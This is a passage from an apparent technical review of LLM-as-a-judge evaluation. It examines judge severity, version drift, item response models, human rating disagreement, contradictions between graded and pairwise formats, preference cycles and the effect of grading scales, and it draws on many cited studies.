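A judge's severity can also vary along the scale. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. But errors in the human scores would produce this pattern even if a judge were unbiased, because the essays with the highest human scores include many that a marker overrated. For the English essays, Sunkavalli avoided this problem by sorting the essays by one trained rater's scores and measuring severity against the other's. Every judge was still more lenient with weak essays than with strong ones on two of the four essay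 sets. The third set showed no such difference, and on the fourth the typical judge was more lenient with strong essays.

### When a judge's version changes

Sunkavalli also compared successive versions of five judges on the Brazilian essays:

| Change of version | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
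| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. Their directions differ even within the Claude Sonnet family, so a user can't predict whether an update will make a judge harsher. A school that changed from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years would see average scores fall by 133 points even if the essays were equally good. The user would need to re-estimate the judge's cutoffs after each update. Having both versions score the same 20 essays is usually enough to detect the change. In Sunkavalli's simulations, this detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays.

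Weighted kappa clearly changed in four of the five cases, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that updates would change severity without changing agreement with people. Sunkavalli also predicted that correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with people, but the largest reversal in the ranking was a difference of 0.029 in weighted kappa, and chance alone could produce reversals of up to 0.107. This null result is weak evidence against the prediction, because the judges' kappas ranged only from 0.18 to 0.38 and the test could have missed reversals large enough to matter in practice. A prediction about accuracy also failed, because the best judge's error was smaller than the typical difference between two trained raters on only one of the four English essay sets.

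Sunkavalli wrote down these hypotheses and the planned analysis before collecting the main data. But the only timestamp is in records that Sunkavalli controls, and the public copy dates from after data collection, so readers can't verify the order independently.

### Categories that judges seldom use

Sachdeva and Boudol checked whether the judges used all five answers to each question. For the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the thresholds had no overall order, but the judges still largely agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76 for violence). This can happen when every judge answers "strongly disagree" for most comments and "strongly agree" for a few, since their agreement is then high even though they hardly use the answers in between.

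People seem to have had the same difficulty. To improve the human scale, the standard analysis of the corpus merges the five answers to each of these three questions into two. The disordered thresholds are therefore better evidence of a problem with the questions than of a difference between people and LLM judges. The summary study can't show whether thresholds are also disordered in ratings of AI outputs, because its software forced them to be in order.

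### Prompts as test items

Small changes to a questionnaire can alter how severely a judge rates, which raises the question of whether the judge has a stable scale. Sunkavalli found that rewording the Portuguese instructions barely changed the ranking of judges by severity (Kendall's τ = 0.89), but rewording the English instructions changed it considerably (τ = 0.56).

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* studies such effects by treating prompts like exam questions. Seven judges rated texts and images with four versions of each prompt, the original and three variants with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. In the graded response model, each version has its own discrimination and cutoffs, but all four share one latent score for each item. The researchers fix the scale's location and unit with a prior that gives the latent scores a mean of 0 and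 a standard deviation of 1.

Reliability here is the share of variance in estimated latent scores that doesn't come from estimation uncertainty. It was often above 0.8 for summaries, but only 0.34 to 0.53 when judges said whether a dialogue response was understandable. That question had just two possible answers, which limits how much we can learn from the ratings. For images, reliability was 0.80 to 0.96, although the prompt versions behaved very differently. But high reliability means only that a judge gives similar ratings when the prompt hardly changes, so a judge that consistently rated responses by their length would also score well.

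The researchers then compare the distance between the latent scores of items with the highest and lowest grades for judges and people. This distance was larger for judges in nearly every case, and they conclude that judges perceive a wider range of quality. But judges could produce the same result without perceiving a wider range if they used the extreme grades less often. Suppose a person and a judge have identical latent scores, but the person gives the top and bottom grades to 20% of items each and the judge to only 2.5% each. If the scores are normally distributed, the median item with a top grade is at 1.28 for the person and 2.24 for the judge, so the distance is 75% larger for the judge.

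The paper also treats a gap between the human and judge latent score distributions as a possible sign of severity. But the prior keeps both averages close to 0, so a severe judge will have higher cutoffs instead of lower latent scores.

Comparing the LLM judges' median latent score at each human grade is simpler and more informative. The median rose with each grade for the coherence of summaries, but sometimes levelled off or fell for the quality of edited images. The researchers conclude that judges and people measure the same thing in text on different scales, but may measure different things in images. The conclusion about images is better supported, because the correlations between human and judge ratings were close to zero. For text, they were only 0.2 to 0.5, and medians can rise steadily even when two raters mostly respond to different qualities.

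### Which items are hard to judge

Two panels can broadly agree on quality and still have trouble with different items. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* measures this difficulty as *residual hardness*, the average size of the gap between a summary's ratings and those the Rasch model predicts. Human and judge hardness had a correlation of 0.145 across the 6,400 combinations of summary and quality. Fitting one model to humans and judges together raised the correlation only to 0.170.

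The differences depended on which quality was being rated. The researchers called a case hard for a panel if its residual hardness was above that panel's median. By this definition, 75% of consistency ratings were hard for the LLM judges and 51% were hard for people, while for coherence the figures were 35% and 57%. Judging consistency requires checking claims against the article, which may have been difficult for such small models.

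The low correlation probably exaggerates the difference between the panels, because hardness for people is averaged over only eight raters and is therefore very noisy. The study doesn't report how well hardness correlates between two halves of the human panel, which would show how high the correlation with judges could be expected to go.

The Rasch model also gives each summary one latent score for all four qualities. A fluent summary that misreports its article will therefore have large residuals even if every rater agrees on both qualities. These residuals arise because a single score is too simple to describe the summary, not because the summary is hard to judge.

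### When there is no single human score

All these methods assume that each item has a human score for the judge to match, but raters often disagree. He et al. examined 400 commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to changes in code. Only 8.5% of the messages received the same grade from all six raters for how well they described the change. Nine raters who judged the readability of code had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.23.

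How much human raters agree with one another varies by task. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people's ratings of 300 responses had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, so a single human score describes each of those responses well.

Even a single rater may consider several ratings of an item reasonable, which *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* calls rating indeterminacy. An earlier version of that paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), separates the variation in human ratings into three parts: people interpret the task differently, they make mistakes, and they have to pick one option even when they find several reasonable.

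Suppose raters must say whether a response is helpful, and 40% of people consider only "yes" reasonable, 20% consider only "no" reasonable, and 40% consider both reasonable. If a quarter of this last group pick "yes", half of all the answers will be "yes". If an LLM judge has the same 40/20/40 split across its ratings but always picks "yes" when it considers both reasonable, it will answer "yes" 80% of the time. An ordered logit would represent this as a difference of 1.39 in severity, although the judge and the people differ only in how they choose between answers they consider reasonable.

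Guerdan and colleagues argue that evaluators can select the wrong LLM judge when they compare judges by their agreement with forced-choice ratings. They recommend asking raters for every option they consider reasonable. The answers would show whether raters who appear to differ in severity have different standards or choose differently when they find more than one option reasonable.

### Do judges reflect human disagreement?

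If people and LLM judges share a scale, some items should divide both groups. With a cutoff at 0, two independent raters disagree 50% of the time about a response with a latent score of 0, and 9% of the time about one with a score of 3. Two studies broadly fit this prediction. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models disagreed with people, and with each other, mainly on texts that divided human coders. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), language models were less certain about legal questions when the three human annotators agreed less.

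But ambiguous wording would also cause disagreement within both groups, whether or not they shared a scale. Identifying contested items is also easier than predicting the distribution of people's answers. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports that language models capture the emotions people identify in a text but not how uncertain people are. It cites Ni and colleagues, who found that language models generally predict human disagreement poorly.

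Human disagreement also makes it harder to measure how well an LLM judge performs. A common method compares the judge with the median human rating and compares people with one another. This favours the judge, because a median is less noisy than one person's rating. A study by He and colleagues instead compared each person with the median of the remaining people. By this standard, the best judge from each of three earlier software studies agreed with people less than people agreed with one another.

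GPT-4-turbo still seemed to judge content better than people did on code summaries that divided the raters. When He and colleagues put a person in the judge's place, that person had the same apparent advantage. The researchers had selected these summaries because the other raters disagreed about them, so those raters were bound to score low on agreement. The person standing in for the judge had played no part in the selection.

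### Rater effects or several dimensions?

One reply to the objection is that people can disagree and still share a scale. Suppose three people have severities of −1, 0 and 1, and a response lies at the cutoff for someone with a severity of 0. They would accept it with probabilities of 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27. Their answers will often differ, but they would rank any set of responses in the same order apart from noise. The analyst then removes each person's severity and takes the response's latent score as the human score. Sunkavalli cites a 2026 paper by Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish that uses the many-facet Rasch model to correct human labels in this way.

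This reply fails if people consistently rank responses in different orders. Suppose response A has excellent reasoning but clumsy prose (2 for reasoning and 0 for fluency), and response B is the reverse. A historian gives reasoning a weight of 0.8 and fluency 0.2, and a casual reader does the opposite:

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Historian | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Casual reader | 0.4 | 1.6 |
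| Average of the two | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Judge with equal weights | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Severity can't explain why the historian and the casual reader disagree, because it moves both of a rater's scores by the same amount. The judge matches the average exactly but agrees with neither person about which response is better. A model with several latent scores per response, and different weights for each rater, would represent all three raters correctly. It would no longer place the responses on one scale, but people and judges could still share a scale for each quality.

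None of the four rater studies fits such a model to people and judges together. To do so, researchers would need separate ratings of each quality, from enough people to estimate how much weight each person gives it. If a judge rates all the qualities in one answer, its overall assessment of the item can influence every rating and make several qualities look like one. In a follow-up test, Sunkavalli asked six of the cheaper judges for each of the five essay scores in a separate prompt. The median correlation between the scores, after accounting for the essay's overall quality, fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

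## Experiments that change the format or the scale

To test whether a response's grades and its wins in comparisons come from the same latent score, researchers have to collect both kinds of judgment on the same responses. If each response has a single latent score, the two formats can differ only because of the cutoffs, noise and the scale factor λ from the joint model of ratings and comparisons. These don't change which response has the higher latent score, but they can still make the formats appear to contradict each other very often.

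### How much contradiction to expect

Suppose response A has a latent score of 1 and response B a latent score of 1.8. A rater assigns grades from 1 to 5 using cutoffs at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, and calls a comparison a tie when the difference seems smaller than 0.5. Without noise, the rater gives both responses a 4 but picks B in the comparison, so the two formats give different results even though the rater is consistent.

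With standard logistic noise in each grade and in the comparison (so λ is 1), the probabilities are:

| | A ahead | Tie | B ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate grades | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| One comparison | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

If the noise is independent, the two formats give the same result for this pair 39% of the time. In 37% of cases one format gives a tie and the other a winner, and in 24% they pick opposite winners. Repeating a single format would give matching results about as often, 42% of the time for two comparisons and 37% for two rounds of grading.

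A contradiction rate of 61% is therefore compatible with a single latent score. A researcher needs to know how many contradictions are outright reversals and how often raters contradict themselves when the format stays the same.

### Early evidence from people and GPT-3.5

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) reported that ratings and comparisons disagreed about 60% of the time, both for people and for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raters graded single responses from Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, on a scale from 1 to 7. Separately, they chose between two responses or called them equal. The researchers then checked whether the response with the higher grade had also won the comparison.

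| | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same result in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the contradictions involve a tie. GPT-3.5's comparison prompt allowed only two answers, and the researchers recorded a tie whenever its choice changed with the order of the responses, which means many of its ties were not expressions of indifference. The grading prompt also required GPT-3.5 to reason step by step first, while the comparison prompt required it to give only its choice.

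The study provides a rough measure of noise in human judgments. One person's choice agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half an agreement when only one side called a tie. Under the same scoring, human ratings and comparisons agreed 63.1% of the time, so changing the format seems to have caused no more disagreement than changing the person. However, the second figure compares two panels of three, which should agree with each other somewhat more than one person agrees with a panel, so the format may still have had a modest effect.

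Both figures are also close to the 56% that unrelated judgments would produce. All the responses came from the same language model, and many pairs were probably too similar for either format to separate reliably. Bansal and colleagues found that the grades were further apart in pairs where the formats agreed, as would be expected if both formats reflected a single latent score with noise.

They attribute the contradictions partly to raters weighing qualities differently in each format. In one of their examples, the people who compared two responses preferred the denser one, while those who graded it marked it down for density. But separate groups of 13 people did the grading and the comparing, so the difference could come from the people rather than the format.

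The format also seemed to change which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one model to predict GPT-3.5's ratings and another to predict its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the chosen responses with a reference model's, the ratings model raised the win rate by 5.3 percentage points and the comparisons model raised it by 11.2. When people rated the responses instead, the gains were 5.0 and 4.3 points. With 553 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the reversed order under ratings could easily be due to chance. Coarse ratings would also shrink the gap, because they produce more ties.

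### Differences that coarse grades hide

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured contradictions in newer judges, using 10,800 pairs of responses from various language models. Its conflict rate counts reversals and cases where only one format has a tie. Among the four judges in the main test, the rate ranged from 23% for Llama-3.1-70B to 37% for Llama-3.2-3B, with GPT-4o at 28%. In a separate test, a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, reached 59%.

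A five-grade scale would produce much of the conflict in the main test even if the judges' ratings had no noise. If the grades are equally common, a fifth of randomly chosen pairs share a grade, so a perfectly consistent judge that never called ties in comparisons would have a conflict rate of 20%. When Wang and colleagues had the judges use a 100-point scale and took the probability-weighted average of the possible scores, the rates fell to 15% for Llama-3.1-70B, 23% for GPT-4o and 29% for Llama-3.2-3B. These rates are upper limits on outright reversals because they still include ties in the comparisons, which almost always count as conflicts when scores are nearly continuous.

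A long scale doesn't help if the judge uses few of its numbers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 graded responses from 0 to 100 and also compared 7,000 pairs of them. The grades tied in 59.8% of pairs, but GPT-5 called a tie in 3.9% of comparisons. Its chance of picking the better response was 60.5% using the grades and 80.6% using the comparisons.

If those figures count ties as coin tosses, the grades were right in about 76% of the pairs they separated, and the comparisons were right in about 82%. Ties therefore explain most of the gap. But pairs with different grades should be easier than average, so if both formats were equally noisy, the grades should have been right more often on those pairs than the comparisons were on all pairs. The comparisons seem to have been less noisy here, which is consistent with a single latent score if λ is below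 1.

In *PersEvalBench* (2026), five judges assessed 403 pairs in which one response used information about the user properly and the other didn't. On a 1-to-5 scale, the better response got the higher grade in 63.0% of pairs, the same grade in 35.9%, and the lower grade in about 1%. When the judges compared the two responses directly, they chose the better one 89.0% of the time. If they erred mainly on pairs with tied grades, one latent score would explain both results.

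*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini gave pairs of responses nearly equal grades, differing on average by 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, respectively. When asked to compare the responses, the judges still picked winners, and often picked a different one when asked again. A single latent score for each response also accounts for this result, which the paper calls a paradox, because a judge's choice should vary when it has to choose between two almost equal scores.

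Licht and colleagues found that probability-weighted grades measured political texts better than comparisons did, which indirectly supports the same explanation. Comparisons had an advantage only over the judges' most likely grades. If the judges had responded to a different quality when comparing, using more of the information in their grades shouldn't have removed that advantage. However, this result concerns accuracy on whole datasets, and the two formats could still conflict on particular texts.

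### When format changes what counts

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence against a single latent score. They rewrote responses to be more assertive, long-winded or flattering without changing the content. Four open judges, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, graded responses from 1 to 7 and compared them in pairs, in both orders.

In one test, the researchers rewrote the losing response in each pair and had the judges assess the pair again. The rewritten response won in about 35% of pairs when the judges compared the responses, but in only 9% when they graded them. In another test, the judges assessed only whether the responses followed their formatting instructions, and all of them did. The judges' grades tied in 85% to 93% of these pairs, while their comparisons tied in 2% to 7%.

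Coarse grades could produce both results. To move from one grade below its rival to one grade above, a response has to cross two cutoffs, so without noise the rewriting must raise its latent score by more than the full width of a grade. In a comparison, the rewriting only has to raise the score by more than the gap between the two responses. Tripathi and colleagues describe their grades as probability-weighted averages, which would register smaller changes. But such averages would almost never tie in 93% of pairs, so at least the analysis of ties must have used whole grades.

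A third test is harder to explain this way. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B assessed a response that followed three formatting instructions and another that broke one, two or all three. The models identified the better response with both comparisons and grades, especially when the other response broke several instructions. After the researchers made the flawed response more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate when it broke one or two instructions, but grades stayed about as accurate as before.

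Assertiveness seems to affect these judges more when they compare responses than when they grade them. If it had raised the flawed response's latent score above the better response's in both formats, the better response couldn't have kept the higher grade, wherever the cutoffs were. Extra noise in comparisons doesn't explain the results well either, since the comparisons were accurate before the rewriting. In a Bridge-style model, the coefficient for assertiveness in γ would depend on the format. Both formats could still share one human score, but the judge would need a separate correction for each.

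Tripathi and colleagues conclude that absolute ratings are more reliable for tasks such as following instructions. This conclusion suits tasks where a computer can check the answer, as it could here. For open-ended responses, the study includes no human judgments of the rewritten versions, so people might also have preferred some of them.

Speech judges show both patterns in *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026). One judge, SQ-LLM, gave recordings the same grade after the researchers made them louder, but preferred the louder version in 59% of comparisons. A wide gap between cutoffs would explain this. SQ-LLM also graded angry speech higher than neutral speech, yet preferred it in only 47% of comparisons, which is weak evidence of a reversal because it isn't significantly below half. Across individual recordings, results from the two formats correlated only weakly, at 0.10 and 0.14 for two judges.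 Small differences and noisy judgments could also make the correlations that low.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

Comparisons can conflict with a single latent score even without grades. If A's score is above B's and B's is above C's, then A's must be above C's. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has a *cyclic* preference.

One such cycle is weak evidence, because noise can cause it. A judge that compared three equally good responses in pairs by tossing a coin would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, responses with latent scores of 0, 0.8 and 1.6 still produce a cycle 16% of the time. A single latent score only rules out cycles in the underlying probabilities, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a probability above one half.

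Bradley–Terry also predicts that the cycle "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" is exactly as likely as the reverse cycle, because the log-odds around any loop add up to zero. In the example, each has a probability of 8%. A researcher could repeat the comparisons many times and check whether one direction is more common, which would be a sharper test than counting cycles.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for cycles in two judges' comparisons on AlpacaEval. GPT-3.5 Turbo's preferences were cyclic for 21% to 23% of prompts, close to the rate for coin tosses. Swapping the order of the responses changed the winner of at least one of the three comparisons for more than 96% of prompts.

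GPT-4 Turbo's preferences formed cycles for 4% of prompts when the three language models differed clearly in quality and 8% when they were similar. These rates are low, but random sampling probably doesn't explain them, because the researchers used the judge's token probabilities and averaged them over both orders. A constant order effect doesn't explain them either, since Cai and colleagues showed that averaging over both orders ranks any two responses correctly when the effect is constant. An order effect that varied from pair to pair could cause cycles, and cycles were more common where order mattered more, but some occurred even when reversing the order changed none of the three pairwise winners.

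When Xu, Ruis and colleagues compared 20 language models by averaging over prompts, the cycles disappeared, but smaller departures from Bradley–Terry remained. GPT-4 Turbo was level with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Bradley–Terry therefore predicts that GPT-4 Turbo would also beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it did so 72% of the time. Win rates averaged over prompts needn't follow Bradley–Terry even if every single comparison does, so this difference doesn't show that individual responses lack a latent score.

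Some studies count patterns of ties as inconsistent even though a latent score permits them. Wang and colleagues found inconsistencies in 7% of sets of four responses for Llama-3.1-70B and 32% for Llama-3.2-3B. In most, A tied with B and B with C, but A and C didn't tie. Latent scores of 0, 0.4 and 0.8 produce this pattern without noise if the rater calls a tie for any difference below 0.5. Adding up the judges' probabilities from both presentation orders, instead of recording a tie when the two verdicts differed, reduced the rates to 2% and 8%. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures how many judgments would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. Its measure also requires two responses that tie with a third to tie with each other, so it would penalise the same harmless pattern.

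### Models that allow cycles

One alternative keeps the latent scores and adds a cyclic part. Suppose the log-odds are 0.9 that A beats B, 0.9 that B beats C and 0.3 that C beats A. These sum to 2.1, so the cyclic part is a third of that, 0.7, in each comparison. Subtracting it leaves 0.2, 0.2 and −0.4, which match latent scores of 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes this method, the Hodge decomposition, for larger sets of comparisons, where it also separates out inconsistencies around longer loops. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) builds the cyclic part into a statistical model, so an analyst can estimate it together with the scores.

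The judge should see each pair in both orders, because otherwise an order effect of 0.7 could produce exactly the same numbers.

The General Preference Model, which *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) analyses, represents each response by one or more points, each on its own plane, instead of a single number. In its simplest form, the preference for one response over another depends on the sine of the angle between them. Three responses spaced 120 degrees apart and equally far from the centre would form a cycle, each beating the next by the same margin. The model can represent any pattern of preferences if it has enough planes, so a good fit would be weak evidence of how a judge chooses.

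*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) assumes that each ranking is consistent but allows a language model to have several. Suppose a model ranks three responses as ABC, BCA or CAB, each a third of the time. It then prefers A to B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B to C and C to A, so its preferences form a cycle even though each ranking is consistent. For a judge, the rankings might reflect different qualities, such as reasoning, fluency and brevity. These qualities can cause cycles only if their weights change from one comparison to another, because fixed weights would give each response a single total score.

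*Voting with the Graph* (2025), by contrast, treats cycles mainly as errors to filter out. It acknowledges that this could discard valid preferences when responses are good in different ways. The low rates for GPT-4 Turbo suggest that a single score is a reasonable approximation for capable judges, at least when the responses differ clearly. When responses are similar, an analyst should check for a cyclic part before interpreting small gaps.

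### Changing the numbers on the scale

Researchers can also keep absolute ratings and change only the scale. Under the ordered logit, this should change the cutoffs but not the latent scores, so the order of the responses should stay the same, apart from noise and ties. But the grades needn't change in proportion. A response with the same latent score on both scales could get 4 out of 5 on one and 9 out of 10 on the other.

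Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six LLM judges rate 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed. The items came from six benchmarks, covering tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same, detecting toxic language and grading summaries. The students waited about a week or more before switching scales. The LLM judges also rated the full set of 5,497 items on every scale.

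The researchers converted all the scores to a range from 0 to 1 and measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, which, unlike Pearson's correlation, falls when one set of ratings is consistently higher than the other. Each judge's agreement with itself across the three scales averaged 0.96 for moral decisions and 0.95 for toxicity. For open-ended answers from MT-Bench, the average was only 0.74, ranging from 0.48 for Mistral 7B to about 0.87 for Llama 3.3 70B.

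Li and colleagues interpret the lower figures as evidence that the scale can change how a judge applies the rubric. But the judges ran at a temperature of 1, and the study doesn't report repeating the ratings on the same scale. Random variation alone could be large. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025), each of 12 judges graded every response ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and a single grade matched the judge's most common grade for that response only 40% to 80% of the time.

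The differences between scales also look more like noise than an effect of the scale's range. For MT-Bench, average agreement was 0.73 between the 0–5 and 0–10 scales, 0.75 between 0–5 and 0–100, and 0.74 between 0–10 and 0–100. If the range mattered much, some pairs should have agreed better than others.

The intraclass correlation is also low when the items are similar in quality, because the same errors are then large relative to the differences between items. On the 0–5 scale, the average gap between human and judge scores was smaller for MT-Bench (8.5% of the range) than for sentence similarity (10.2%), but the intraclass correlation was also lower (0.52 versus 0.91).

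Agreement between people and judges on all 150 items was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. Li and colleagues conclude that 0–5 gives the best alignment, but the differences are small, and reruns on the same scale varied by as much. When the researchers changed only the temperature, Llama's agreement with people on the 0–10 scale ranged from 0.69 to 0.75, and Gemini's on 0–100 ranged from 0.70 to 0.78.

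The low figure for 0–10 may also be due more to the human raters than to the LLM judges. The six men agreed with one another less on that scale (0.84, versus 0.90 on each of the others), while the six women agreed about equally well on all three. The LLM judges agreed with one another slightly better on 0–10 than on the other scales.

The results are therefore consistent with an ordered logit in which the latent scores stay fixed and the cutoffs change. But they can't single out that explanation, because moving the cutoffs, changing the latent scores and adding noise can all lower the intraclass correlation. With repeated ratings on each scale, a researcher could fit one model with shared latent scores and separate cutoffs, fit another with separate latent scores for each scale, and see which better predicts new ratings.

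Girrbach and colleagues provide a simpler check on what finer scales add. Their judges graded 5,000 pairs of responses on 1-to-5 and 1-to-10 scales, and the researchers compared the grades with GPT-4's preferences. Averaged over the 12 judges:

| | 1-to-5 scale | 1-to-10 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Same order as GPT-4 | 34% | 43% |
| Tie | 53% | 36% |
| Opposite order | 13% | 21% |

For GPT-4, the ten-grade scale broke many ties but added almost as many disagreements as agreements. Extra cutoffs would have this effect if most of the tied responses had latent scores that were close relative to the noise. The finer scale was more useful for Llama 70B, adding 11 percentage points of agreement and 4 of disagreement.
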